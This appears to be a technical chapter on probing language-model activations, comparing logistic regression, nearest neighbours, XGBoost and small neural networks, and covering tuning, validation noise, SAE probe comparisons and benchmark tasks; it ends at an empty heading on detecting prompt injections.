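Standardising the entries gives noisy ones as much influence on the distance as useful ones. Standardising principal components is worse, as *RoFE* (Qiao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves. The paper studies existing neural networks, pretrained to classify small tables, that rescale every input column to the same variance. Their inputs here are the principal components of vectors from image and text models. When the PCA keeps all $n-1$ components of $n$ labelled examples, the rescaling puts every pair of examples exactly $\sqrt{2n}$ apart (10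 for 50 examples), regardless of what they contain. For a new example, the components with the least variance have the most influence on which labelled examples are nearest, and with few examples those components are mostly noise.

Randomly rotating the components before rescaling avoids the collapse because it spreads the variance almost evenly across the columns. On 20 text tasks with 50 labelled examples per class, using vectors from the text model ELECTRA, Qiao and colleagues found that the rotation raised the average AUC from 0.697 to 0.722. A linear probe scored 0.710. The rotation gave no benefit when they used all the available labels. Their classifier was not nearest neighbours, so the size of the gain does not apply to that method. The result about equal distances does, because it follows from geometry alone and holds for any method that compares examples by distance.

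### How XGBoost builds its trees

A decision tree sorts activations by a series of threshold tests, such as whether entry 812 is above 0.3. Each activation ends in one leaf, and the leaf holds a number. Boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors that remain after the earlier ones:

$$s(a) = f_1(a) + f_2(a) + \dots + f_K(a), \qquad p = \sigma(s(a)).$$

XGBoost is a widely used program for this, which Chen and Guestrin (2016) describe in *XGBoost*. Trees are awkward to optimise because a small change to a threshold changes the predictions in jumps. Chen and Guestrin deal with this by replacing the loss with a parabola around the current predictions, which leaves a simple sum to minimise for each new tree $f$:

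$$\sum_i \Big[ g_i f(a_i) + \tfrac{1}{2} h_i f(a_i)^2 \Big] + \gamma T + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_j^2 .$$

Here $T$ is the number of leaves and $w_j$ is the number in leaf $j$. The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set a cost per leaf and a penalty on large leaf values. The terms $g_i$ and $h_i$ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the current score of text $i$. For the log loss they are

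$$g_i = p_i - y_i, \qquad h_i = p_i(1 - p_i).$$

All the texts in a leaf receive the same value, so their derivatives can be added up. If $G$ is the sum of $g_i$ in a leaf and $H$ the sum of $h_i$, the leaf contributes $Gw + \tfrac12 (H + \lambda) w^2$, apart from the cost $\gamma$. This is smallest at

$$w = -\frac{G}{H + \lambda},$$

where its value is $-\tfrac12 G^2/(H+\lambda)$. For the log loss, $G$ is the number of positives that the current probabilities predict for the leaf minus the number actually there. A leaf with more positives than predicted gets a positive value.

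The gain from splitting a leaf into a left and a right part is the resulting fall in the objective. Let $Q = G^2/(H+\lambda)$ for any group of texts, with the subscripts $L$ and $R$ marking the two parts and no subscript for the whole leaf. Then

$$\text{gain} = \tfrac12\,(Q_L + Q_R - Q) - \gamma .$$

The exact version of the algorithm sorts the texts by each entry in turn, calculates the gain at every possible threshold and makes the split with the largest gain. With 1,024 texts and 3,584 entries, the first split alone has about 3.7 million candidates.

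Take two positives and two negatives that all start with a probability of 0.5, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$. Each positive has $g = -0.5$, each negative has $g = 0.5$, and all four have $h = 0.25$. A split that puts the negatives on the left and the positives on the right gives $G_L = 1$, $G_R = -1$ and $H_L = H_R = 0.5$, so

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{1.5} + \frac{1}{1.5} - 0\right] = 0.67 .$$

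A split that separates only one negative from the other three texts has a gain of 0.17. After the perfect split, the leaf values are $-0.67$ and $0.67$, which raises the positives' predicted probability from 0.5 to 0.66. A second tree with the same split would add 0.47 to their score and raise the probability to 0.76. In practice, XGBoost usually multiplies each tree's values by a small learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, the first tree would raise the probability only to 0.52, which leaves most of the fitting to later trees and limits each tree's influence.

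The same formula shows why XGBoost can fail on exclusive-or. If the four texts sit at the corners of the square, any split on one entry leaves a positive and a negative on each side, so $G_L = G_R = 0$ and the gain is zero. Splitting each half again on the other entry would gain 0.2 per half, but the algorithm evaluates one split at a time and stops before the second split. In a larger sample, chance imbalances give both useful and useless entries a slightly positive gain. If all 3,584 entries have similar distributions, the first split has roughly a 2 in 3,584 chance of falling on one of the two relevant entries. Once a branch splits on one of them, the other has a large gain and is easy to find. Deeper trees and additional trees offer more opportunities, but XGBoost may still fail to find exclusive-or in an activation, even though a tree can represent it.

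### A minimum weight that can rule out every split

According to the XGBoost documentation, min_child_weight is the smallest sum of $h_i$ allowed in a leaf, and its default is 1. The limit is therefore not a fixed number of texts. At a starting probability of 0.5, each text contributes 0.25, so a leaf needs at least four texts. The default would forbid the perfect split in the example above, where each leaf has a sum of only 0.5.

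At a value of 9, the highest that Kantamneni and colleagues tried, each leaf needs 36 texts and a split needs 72. If each tree trains on a random 70% of the texts, the training set must have at least 103. With fewer, every tree is a single leaf, all texts get the same score and the AUC is 0.5. A researcher might then conclude that the activations contain no information about the label, even though the trees never used the activations.

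The requirement becomes stricter as training proceeds. A text with a predicted probability of 0.9 contributes 0.09, so a leaf needs 100 such texts to reach 9, or 910 texts if their probability is 0.99. This can be useful with plenty of data, since it stops the program from refining predictions that are already confident, but it makes the setting hard to interpret as a minimum group size.

### Signals spread over many entries

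Each split in a tree tests a single entry. This works well for tables with columns such as age and income, but poorly for activations, because a concept usually lies along a direction that mixes many entries.

Let an activation have 100 independent entries, each normally distributed with a variance of 1, and let each entry's average be 0.3 higher for positives than for negatives. When two normal distributions have the same spread and their averages are $\delta$ standard deviations apart, the AUC is $\Phi(\delta/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. A single entry therefore has an AUC of

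$$\Phi(0.3/\sqrt2) = 0.58 .$$

Adding all 100 entries moves the class averages 30 apart, while the standard deviation rises only to $\sqrt{100} = 10$. The averages are now three standard deviations apart, and the sum has an AUC of

$$\Phi(3/\sqrt2) = 0.98 .$$

A linear probe with equal weights computes this sum. A tree of depth five can test at most five entries on the way to any leaf, and even the sum of five entries has an AUC of only 0.68. Five levels already divide 1,024 texts among 32 leaves, an average of 32 texts per leaf, so a deeper tree would soon run out of data.

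Boosting makes up for much of this because it adds the trees' outputs together. A hundred single-split trees, each splitting a different entry at the midpoint between the class averages, amount to a vote of the 100 entries. That vote has an AUC of about 0.96, and replacing each value with a yes or no loses little information.

Choosing the right entries from limited data is harder. Suppose the 100 useful entries are mixed with 3,484 useless ones, and all are ranked by the apparent gap between their class averages. With 1,000 balanced training texts, nearly all of the top 50 would be useful. With 100 texts, about 36 of the top 50 would be useless entries whose class averages differ by chance. Having so few texts also hurts a linear probe, but it doesn't have to rely on a short list of entries.

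Trees fall further behind a weighted sum when the signal is spread over more entries. If the same total separation of three standard deviations is spread evenly over all 3,584 entries, a single entry has an AUC of 0.51. The ideal weighted sum still has an AUC of 0.98, while an ideal set of 250 one-split trees, each on a different entry, reaches 0.67. Deeper trees can use more entries, but each further split is chosen using fewer texts.

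Nearest neighbours does not have to select entries, but it uses a signal spread across many entries less efficiently than a weighted sum does. In the version with 100 entries, the squared distance between two texts averages 200 if they belong to the same class and 209 if they do not, with a standard deviation of about 28. A single neighbour is therefore weak evidence of a text's class, and a large $k$ helps by averaging over many neighbours.

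XGBoost can also restrict each tree to a random subset of the entries, which forces different trees to use different entries. Whether this helps depends on how the information is spread across the entries. In a test on simulated particle collisions with 28 columns, Chen and Guestrin found that using half the columns per tree lowered the AUC from 0.830 to 0.825, and they suggest that only a few columns mattered. If the signal were spread evenly over hundreds of entries, each subset would still contain much of it.

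### Trees and rotated features

Rotating the activations so that one axis runs along the sum puts all the information in the spread signal into a single entry, where a tree needs little more than one split to use it. Rotation can therefore change a tree completely. It leaves the distances between texts unchanged, so it doesn't affect nearest neighbours, and it doesn't affect logistic regression with an L2 penalty either.

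Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, measured this effect on ordinary tables. They compared three tree methods, including XGBoost, with four kinds of neural network on 45 datasets, and the trees did better at every tuning budget. When they randomly rotated the columns of their classification tables, the neural networks did better than the trees. One network, a ResNet made of simple fully connected layers, scored about the same before and after.

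Their explanation draws on a theorem that Andrew Ng published in 2004. In the worst case, a learning method that ignores the orientation of the axes needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features. Such a method must first find which directions are useless, whereas a tree can leave out a useless column. Trees therefore have an advantage when the useful information is in a few columns, but lose it when a rotation mixes useful and useless columns together. Consistent with this, rotation hurt the trees' performance less when the less important half of the columns was removed first.

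Later work repeated the test on other methods. *TabPFN* (2022) introduced one of the networks pretrained on small tables, and again found boosted trees highly sensitive to rotation and an ordinary neural network unaffected, with TabPFN in between. *ExcelFormer* (2023) describes a network designed to be tied more closely to the original columns, and the parts responsible for this also made its performance drop more under rotation. *Back To The Roots* (2023) applies the same reasoning to particle physics, where the original measurements have a physical meaning that a rotation destroys. These results don't make trees the best choice for every table, and *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (2023) notes that published comparisons have often favoured one side or the other.

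Activations resemble the rotated tables more than the original ones, but these results may not carry over to probes. Grinsztajn and colleagues excluded tables with more than one column for every ten examples, and a probe trained on 1,024 activations of length 3,584 exceeds that limit by a factor of 35. They also dropped tables on which logistic regression came within 5% of stronger methods, as it often does on probing tasks. The massive values in particular entries do line up with the axes, but they carry little information that a tree could use for a task like sentiment.

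Sparse autoencoder latents should suit trees better, since one split on the "living room" latent can separate most of the texts. Kantamneni and colleagues did not test trees on latents.

By contrast, boosted trees clearly outperformed logistic regression in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). The classifiers used 166 individually meaningful features computed from hardware measurements, such as how much power use varied and how fast memory use rose. XGBoost classified 98.1% of 30-second windows correctly, compared with 89.8% for logistic regression. The paper attributes the gap to interactions between features, but it could also come from single features with curved or threshold effects, which trees capture easily and logistic regression does not.

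### Small neural networks

A neural network with one hidden layer computes

$$u = \text{ReLU}(Wa + c), \qquad p = \sigma(v \cdot u + b),$$

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each row of $W$ is the weight vector of a small linear probe. The hidden unit passes on that probe's score if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, and the last step takes a weighted sum of the results. Without the ReLU, the whole network would reduce to a linear probe with weights $W^\top v$.

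Two hidden units are enough for exclusive-or. Let $u_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $u_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, and score each text by $u_1 + u_2 - 1$:

| Entries | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, -1)$ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $(-1, 1)$ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| $(-1, -1)$ | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

A neural network can also use a signal spread across many entries, because a single hidden unit can add them all up. It shares this strength with a linear probe, but it can represent interactions between entries as well.

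A small neural network has many more parameters than logistic regression. On activations of length 3,584, a hidden layer of 64 units needs $3{,}584 \times 64$ weights and 64 constants, and the output needs another 64 weights and one constant. That makes 229,505 parameters, against 3,585 for logistic regression. Nearly all of them are in the first layer, so the size of the probe depends far more on the width of that layer than on the number of layers. Adding two more hidden layers of 64 units brings the total to only 237,825, while reducing a single hidden layer to 16 units cuts it to 57,377.

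With 1,024 training texts, logistic regression can already match any set of labels, so a non-linear probe's extra parameters only add many more ways to fit them, including ones that depend on accidental interactions between entries. An activation with 3,584 entries has about 6.4 million pairs of entries. Suppose 40 texts have random labels, and each label is predicted from whether two entries have the same sign. If the entries are independent noise, the best pair will match about 36 of the 40 labels by luck, while the best single entry will match about 31. Distinguishing a real interaction from these accidents requires enough labelled texts. A linear probe avoids the problem because it doesn't use interactions.

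Training starts from small random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the log loss. For one text, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights of hidden unit $m$ is

$$(p - y)\, v_m\, a$$

if the unit is active, and zero if it is not. As in logistic regression, each text's contribution is its own activation multiplied by an error. The difference is that the multiplier now depends on $v_m$ and on whether the unit is active, so different units can specialise in different groups of texts.

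By this formula, plain gradient descent changes the weights only along directions that appear in the training activations. When there are fewer texts than entries, some directions are missing from those activations. The random starting weights remain along the missing directions and add noise to the scores of new texts that vary in them. A penalty on the size of the weights, called weight decay in this setting, shrinks this leftover part. Logistic regression has no such leftover, because at its minimum the weight vector is exactly a sum of training activations.

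Kantamneni and colleagues trained their networks with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that scales the step for each weight separately. This scaling depends on the axes, so rotating the inputs can change the trained network, although rotation had little effect on the fully connected network in Grinsztajn and colleagues' experiment.

A neural network's loss can have many minima, unlike that of a penalised logistic regression. Two runs with different random starts usually end with different weights and somewhat different scores, and a fair evaluation must allow for this variation. The learning rate and when training stops also affect the result.

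### Cost and readability

The methods divide their computation differently between training and use. The figures below assume 1,024 training texts with activations of length 3,584, XGBoost with 250 trees of depth five, and a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units. The estimate for training XGBoost uses a formula from Chen and Guestrin, in which computation grows with the number of trees, their depth and the number of values in the training table.

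| Probe | Work to train | Work per new text | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.3 million multiplications per pass through the data | 3,584 multiplications | 3,585 |
| Nearest neighbours | None | 3.7 million squared differences | 3.7 million |
| XGBoost | About 4.6 billion steps in total | At most 1,250 comparisons | About 23,500 |
| Neural network | About 470 million multiplications per pass | 229,440 multiplications | 229,505 |

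Logistic regression and the neural network typically need dozens or hundreds of training passes. For the same number of passes, the network takes about 64 times as much computation to train. XGBoost takes a lot of computation to train but very little to use, since each tree needs only five comparisons. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) uses XGBoost alongside neural networks to estimate a model's uncertainty about its code, citing its efficient training and different kind of fit. Nearest neighbours needs no training, but the computation for each text grows with every stored example.

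All of these probes need little computation compared with the language model itself. A model with 9 billion parameters performs roughly 9 billion multiplications for each token it reads, about 2,500 times the work of the nearest-neighbours probe. The differences between probes matter mainly to researchers who train thousands of them to compare layers, tasks and settings.

Of the three non-linear methods, nearest neighbours makes individual predictions the easiest to inspect, because a researcher can read the texts that produced the score. If an email gets a high spam score and its closest neighbours are all airline newsletters, the probe may be responding to newsletters. However, the neighbours don't show which aspect of the activations made them close, and the method gives no general rule.

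A tree consists of explicit rules, but a condition such as "entry 812 is above 0.3" means little when entry 812 has no known meaning. The score is also a sum over hundreds of trees, which is too many to follow by reading the splits. XGBoost can report which entries contributed the most gain, but when the signal is spread across many similar entries, the ranking partly reflects which of them the trees happened to split on.

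A linear probe learns a single direction, which researchers can compare with others or remove from the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes. A neural network with 64 hidden units has 64 directions, and which of them affect the score varies from text to text. The score still has a gradient at almost every point, so researchers can calculate which small change to a given activation would raise it most, though the direction of that change may differ for another text. XGBoost and nearest-neighbours probes provide no such direction, because XGBoost's score changes only at thresholds and a nearest-neighbours score changes only when the set of neighbours changes.

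## Tuning the probes and choosing between them

A good method with a badly chosen hyperparameter can lose to a worse one, so any comparison of probes partly measures how well someone tuned them. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings of each method on each dataset and kept the one with the highest validation AUC. They searched these ranges:

| Probe | Setting | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | $C$ | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{5}$ |
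| PCA regression | Components | 1 to 100, or to the number of texts if smaller |
| Nearest neighbours | Neighbours | Up to 100, or to one fewer than the number of texts if smaller |
| XGBoost | Trees | 50 to 250, in steps of 50 |
| | Depth | 2 to 5 |
| | Learning rate | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| | Share of texts used per tree | 0.7 to 1 |
| | Share of entries used per tree | 0.7 to 1 |
| | L1 penalty on leaf values | 0.001 to 10 |
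| | L2 penalty on leaf values | 0.001 to 10 |
| | min_child_weight | 1 to 9 |
| Neural network | Hidden layers | 1, 2 or 3 |
| | Units per layer | 16, 32 or 64 |
| | Learning rate | Five values from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$ |
| | Weight decay | Five values from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$ |

For the first three methods, the ten values form a grid, each roughly a fixed multiple of the one before. XGBoost and the neural network have too many combinations of settings to try them all, so the researchers drew ten at random.

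### What ten trials can cover

Ten trials are enough for a method with one setting. Neighbouring values of $C$ in the grid differ by a factor of about 13, so every value in the range is within a factor of 3.6 of one the researchers tried. The grid is coarse, but its wide range is useful because the scale of activations varies so much between language models.

The neural network has $3 \times 3 \times 5 \times 5 = 225$ combinations of settings, and ten trials cover 4% of them. The search covers a smaller share for XGBoost, which has five possible numbers of trees, four depths and six other settings. Even with only three values for each of those six, there would be 14,580 combinations.

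A sparse search can still succeed if good settings are common. The chance that at least one of ten random draws falls among the best 5% of settings is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40,$$

and raising it to 95% takes 59 draws. But ten draws have a 94% chance of including one from the best quarter. If all the settings in that quarter work about equally well, ten trials are plenty. If only a few settings work well, the search will miss them more often than not.

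Some of the XGBoost trials are also wasted on small datasets, where a high min_child_weight rules out every split. With 30 balanced texts, six-fold validation leaves 25 for training in each round, and any value of 4 or more prevents splitting. If the values are drawn uniformly from the whole numbers 1 to 9, two-thirds of the trials produce only trees without splits. The lowest learning rate, 0.001, causes a milder problem: even 250 trees can raise a predicted probability only from 0.5 to about 0.62, so each new tree learns from nearly the same errors as the last. The probe may still rank the texts well, which is all that AUC measures.

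If a study using this search finds that linear probes beat non-linear ones, the finding applies to probes tuned with ten trials. That is useful to someone with little time for tuning, but it doesn't show that a well-tuned network would lose. Testing that would require increasing the number of trials until the networks and trees stopped improving. Grinsztajn and colleagues did something similar for ordinary tabular data, comparing methods across many different numbers of tuning trials.

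The ten-trial limit matters less for conclusions about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Once the latents are fixed, an SAE probe has only its penalty to tune, so ten trials cover it as well as they cover logistic regression on raw activations. Poorly tuned networks and trees would weaken the baselines and make SAE probes look better by comparison, so the limit cannot explain why SAE probes fail to improve on the baselines.

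### Validation with few labels

The more texts a researcher holds back for validation, the fewer remain for training. Kantamneni and colleagues changed their validation method according to the number of labelled texts available, not counting the test set:

| Labelled texts | How they chose the setting |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | Highest AUC on the training texts themselves |
| 4 to 12 | Leave-two-out cross-validation |
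| 13 to 128 | Six-fold cross-validation |
| More than 128 | Train on 80%, validate on 20% |

With two or three training texts, nearly every setting of a logistic regression ranks them perfectly. Training AUC therefore rarely distinguishes between settings, and the choice depends on how the software breaks ties.

Leave-two-out cross-validation holds back two texts, trains on the rest and scores the pair, then repeats this for every possible pair. AUC compares positives with negatives, so at least two texts must be held back. Each pair needs its own probe for every setting, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from 66 with 12 texts to 8,128 with 128 texts. For this reason, the documentation for *LeavePOut* in the Python library scikit-learn recommends other methods for large datasets. Six-fold cross-validation divides the texts into six groups and holds back each group once, so it needs only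 six probes per setting.

Many of the pairs are useless for computing AUC. With six positives and six negatives, only $6 \times 6 = 36$ of the 66 pairs contain both classes. The other 30 contain two positives or two negatives, and their AUC is undefined. Kantamneni and colleagues' statement of the rule does not cover these pairs. Two simple solutions would lead to the same choice of setting. One is to drop the 30 pairs. The other is to score each of them as 0.5, which turns an average of $m$ on the mixed pairs into

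$$\frac{36m + 30 \times 0.5}{66}.$$

An average of 0.90 becomes 0.72, but the setting with the highest $m$ still ranks first. If the software included undefined values in the average, every setting's score would be undefined, and the scores could not be used to choose a setting.

Six-fold cross-validation can have the same problem. With 13 texts, each fold has only two or three members, and a random split will often produce folds that contain a single class. Stratified folds avoid this by keeping the class proportions as equal as possible across folds. According to scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* guide, the library stratifies by default when the user specifies the number of folds and the model is a classifier.

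### How noisy the choice is

A validation AUC is an estimate from a limited number of texts. A standard approximation that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982 gives its standard error, the typical size of the error due to the particular texts that happen to be in the set. For a probe with true AUC $A$, scored on $n_+$ positives and $n_-$ negatives, the squared standard error is

$$\frac{A(1-A) + (n_+ - 1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A} - A^2\right) + (n_- - 1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A} - A^2\right)}{n_+\, n_-}.$$

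With 1,024 labelled texts, the 80/20 split leaves about 205 for validation. If the classes are balanced and the true AUC is 0.9, the standard error of the validation AUC is about 0.022. About 95% of validation sets of that size would then give an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94.

Comparing two probes on the same texts is more precise than this suggests, because both tend to do worse on the same difficult texts. Suppose one probe has a true AUC of 0.90 and the other 0.89. If the errors in their measured AUCs were independent, the worse probe would score higher 38% of the time. With a correlation of 0.8 between those errors, it would still score higher 24% of the time.

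The best validation score among many settings also tends to be too high. If ten settings all had a true AUC of 0.90 and independent errors, the highest of their validation scores would average 0.93. If their errors had the same correlation of 0.8, it would average about 0.915. These errors limit the benefit of a longer search. Fifty-nine draws will probably include one of the best settings, but a researcher with 205 validation texts may not be able to tell which it is.

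The noise can rise as labels are added. With 128 texts, six-fold cross-validation uses every text once for validation, and the standard error at an AUC of 0.9 is about 0.03. The formula is only a rough guide here, because the six probes train on overlapping texts. With 129 texts, the rule switches to a single split with 26 validation texts, and the standard error roughly doubles to 0.06. The validation set reaches 128 texts again only when there are 640 labelled texts. Five-fold cross-validation on all 1,024 texts would have reduced the standard error from 0.022 to about 0.010, but would have taken about five times as much training.

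Test scores in this benchmark are usually more precise. The average test set has 1,945 texts, which gives a standard error of about 0.007, but the smallest have 100, which gives 0.03. Averaging over 113 datasets reduces random error by a further factor of about ten, so the benchmark can detect small average differences between methods even when the choice of method on a single dataset is unreliable.

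### The best-of-set comparison

A researcher who has tuned several methods will usually pick the one with the highest validation AUC. Kantamneni and colleagues based their main test of SAE probes on this practice and called it the "quiver of arrows", where each arrow is a method. For a set of tuned methods $P$, let $p^*$ be the method with the highest validation AUC, and define

$$T(P) = \text{test AUC of } p^*.$$

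If $N$ is a set of new methods, the benefit of adding them is

$$\Delta = T(P \cup N) - T(P).$$

A set can do worse after an addition. Take these made-up scores on one dataset:

| Method | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Neural network | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| PCA regression | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| XGBoost | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| New method | 0.93 | 0.89 |

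Without the new method, the researcher picks logistic regression and gets a test AUC of 0.92. When the new method is available, the researcher picks it and gets 0.89, so $\Delta = -0.03$. If the new method had a validation AUC of 0.90 instead, the researcher would stay with logistic regression and $\Delta$ would be zero, whatever the new method's test AUC.

These zeros make the average benefit look small. If the new method scores best on validation for one dataset in ten and improves the test AUC by 0.02 on those datasets, the average benefit is only 0.002. That average is the right figure for deciding whether to add the method to one's usual set, but it doesn't show how useful the method is on particular tasks. It therefore helps to report how often the new method scores best on validation and how much the test AUC changes when it does.

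Adding a method that is as good as the best existing one does not lower test AUC on average, because both have the same true AUC. Adding a worse method lowers it whenever that method scores highest on validation by luck. If there is only one other method, the new one's true AUC is 0.02 lower, and the errors have the same size and correlation as before, the worse method will be chosen about 8% of the time. This lowers test AUC by about 0.0016 on average.

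The risk grows with each probe added. Kantamneni and colleagues added six SAE probes to five baselines, using dictionaries of three widths with either 16 or 128 latents. They acknowledge that this could count against SAEs, since each extra probe is another chance of a lucky validation score. They also compared test AUCs directly, without the best-of-set procedure, and the SAE probes still did worse than the baselines.

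### Choosing by test score

Comparing the best test AUC among the baselines with the best test AUC among the new probes favours the side with more candidates. Suppose one side has five probes and the other has 50, all with a true AUC of 0.90. On a test set of 1,945 texts, with independent errors, the best of the five would average 0.908 and the best of the 50 would average 0.916. On a test set of 100 texts, the gap would be roughly four times as large. Errors that the probes share would narrow the gap but not eliminate it.

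If researchers choose each side's probe on validation texts, the side with 50 candidates will still get a higher validation score. But they don't use the test texts to choose, so the expected test AUC is 0.90 for both sides.

SAE probes are especially exposed to this problem because they come in so many versions, with different dictionary widths, L0s and numbers of latents. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same study, reports that SAE probes at first seemed to be winning on some very noisy datasets. When the researchers chose by validation AUC instead of taking the highest test AUC, they could not reliably identify whether the baseline or the SAE probe was better. They concluded that their earlier choices had probably been right by chance. SAE probes may really have been better on a few of those datasets, but that would not help someone who could not tell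 which ones.

The researchers used average test AUC to choose SAEs with a high L0. This also favours SAE probes, but probably only slightly, because they looked for trends across all the datasets instead of choosing an SAE for each dataset. The bias cannot explain a result that went against SAEs.

### Which layer to use

Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B for all 113 tasks because the baselines did best there overall. In the discussion below *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a reader objected that this could be unfair to SAEs. The model might represent a concept with a few latents at one layer but spread it more widely at layer 20. A baseline could still combine many weakly related features there, but a probe restricted to a few latents could not. The reader suggested adding every method at several layers to the best-of-set comparison. Someone agreed in reply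 that using a single layer could favour the baselines somewhat, but said they would be surprised if the difference were large.

The objection is sound in principle, but the proposed remedy would make selection noisier. Using five layers would turn 11 candidates into 55, and validation sets of 205 texts are already too small to separate close candidates reliably. A single layer chosen by its average result over many tasks is hardly affected by noise, but it may be wrong for some tasks. Whether it is better to choose a layer separately for each task depends on how much the best layer varies between tasks.

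Anyone with enough computing power can test this with *SAE Probes Benchmark*, a Python package based on the study's code that takes the layer as an input and runs both baseline and SAE probes on the same tasks. Running the language model once on each text collects activations from every layer, so most of the extra work is training the probes. Other researchers have since used the tasks with other models and dictionaries. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) used them in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* to test whether individual neurons work as well as learned dictionary items.

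For a single task, the simplest approach is to treat the layer as another hyperparameter. *Probes*, a software library for training linear probes, includes a function that finds the layer with the best validation accuracy. That layer's score will be too high for the same reason as before, but the overestimate is smaller than it would be if the layers' errors were independent, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and so share much of their error. This similarity also helps identify lucky results. If layers 18 to 22 all have AUCs near 0.90 and layer 31 reaches 0.91, but layers 30 and 32 are near 0.86, the peak is probably luck and layer 20 is the safer choice.

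### A tuning procedure

The following procedure suits a single task with anything from a few dozen to a few thousand labelled texts:

1. Set the test texts aside before training anything. A hundred balanced texts give a standard error of about 0.03 at an AUC of 0.9, so they cannot settle a difference of 0.01.
2. Divide the remaining texts into five or six stratified folds, with no more folds than there are texts in the smaller class. Keep the same folds for every method, so that the methods face the same difficult texts.
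3. Compute any standardisation or principal components from the training folds only, and repeat this in each round.
4. Train logistic regressions on every third or fourth layer, with about ten values of $C$ over a wide range. If the best $C$ is at either end, extend the range. Then try the layers around the best one.
5. Tune the other methods at that layer. Ten values are enough for PCA regression and nearest neighbours. For XGBoost and neural networks, keep adding random trials until the best validation AUC has stopped rising, and lower the limit on min_child_weight if the dataset is small. If a non-linear method comes close to logistic regression, try it at other layers too, since its best layer may be different.
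6. Repeat the best few settings with new folds, and with new random starts for the neural networks. A setting that was only lucky the first time will usually fall back.
7. Choose the method with the highest average validation AUC. If logistic regression is within the noise of the winner, choose logistic regression, which is cheaper to run and easier to inspect.
8. Retrain the chosen probe on all the texts outside the test set, and score it once on the test set.

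To evaluate a new kind of probe, a researcher should run steps 2 to 7 twice, once with the new probe among the candidates and once without it, and compare the two test scores. The new probe and the strongest alternative should get similar numbers of trials, and the report should state those numbers. This procedure assumes that the validation texts resemble the test texts and have equally reliable labels. When this assumption failed, Kantamneni and colleagues stopped choosing probes by validation AUC and compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

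## How the five methods compare when labels are plentiful

On the 113-task benchmark of Kantamneni and colleagues, logistic regression had the highest test AUC more often than any of the other four baseline probes. The probes used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with balanced classes and 1,024 training texts per task, or as many as a smaller dataset could supply. The comparison included one tuned probe per method on each task, so no method had extra chances of a lucky test score.

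With five methods, one could come first most often by winning only 24 of the 113 tasks. A method can also win most tasks and still have a lower average AUC than another. If it beat the other method by 0.001 on 60 tasks and lost by 0.02 on the remaining 53, its average AUC would be about 0.009 lower. The paper's text gives neither the number of wins for each method nor their average AUCs. The ranking is a good reason to try logistic regression first, but it doesn't show how much AUC a researcher would lose by using another method.

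Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, where the baselines did best, by a slim margin, at layer 16, about halfway through the model. They used this repeat to study SAE probes and didn't rank the five baselines again, so the ranking comes from only one language model.

### The tasks and their difficulty

In 21 of the tasks, the probe predicts whether a text contains a particular two-word phrase, such as "living room" or "credit card". In others, it predicts a fact connected with a name (whether a place is in Texas, whether a historical figure was American), the kind of text (spam, clickbait, Python code) or whether an answer to a science question is correct. Many tasks come in groups, such as three on New York boroughs, three on US time zones and three on programming languages. A method that does well on one task in a group will probably do well on the others,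 so the benchmark contains fewer than 113 independent tests.

Kantamneni and colleagues list logistic regression's AUC for a random selection of the tasks. The caption says 60, but the table has 46 rows. These ten show the range:

| Question | AUC of logistic regression |
|---|---|
| Does the text contain the phrase "living room"? | 1.000 |
| Is the message spam? | 0.999 |
| Does the named athlete play basketball? | 0.995 |
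| Did a person or ChatGPT-3.5 write the text? | 0.975 |
| Does the sentence contain the answer to the question? | 0.926 |
| Does the first sentence leave open whether the second is true? | 0.856 |
| Does the tweet express happiness? | 0.787 |
| Was the historical figure a politician? | 0.750 |
| Is the common-sense statement true? | 0.695 |
| Is the medical text about a digestive disease? | 0.618 |

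Of the 46 tasks, 21 have an AUC of at least 0.99 and 11 have an AUC below 0.9. The average AUC is 0.93 and the median is 0.98.

Logistic regression already has an AUC of at least 0.99 on the 21 easiest tasks, so no method can beat it by more than 0.01 there, and a single text can decide which method comes first. A balanced test set of 1,945 texts has about 946,000 pairs of one positive and one negative, so one negative that outscores 95 positives lowers the AUC by 0.0001. In a count of wins, a lead of 0.0001 counts as much as a lead of 0.05. The 11 hardest tasks account for about four-fifths of the total gap between logistic regression and a perfect score, so a better method would have to show its advantage mainly on those.

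Some of the tasks are easy because a superficial cue, such as text length, predicts the label. On each of three tasks that classify news articles by category, a single SAE latent that responds to text length had an AUC of about 0.99. Any competent classifier will find a cue like that, so these tasks can't distinguish between methods either.

A clear lead for the neural network or the trees on a task would be better evidence that it needs a non-linear probe than a low AUC, which can have other causes. For example, the common-sense statements come from a dataset built as a game to expose the limits of AI, and Gemma-2-9B may never have learned which of them are true. In that case, its activations lack the answer and no probe can recover it. Wrong labels would also lower every method's AUC, and some tasks may need more than 1,024 training texts.

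### Detecting prompt injections

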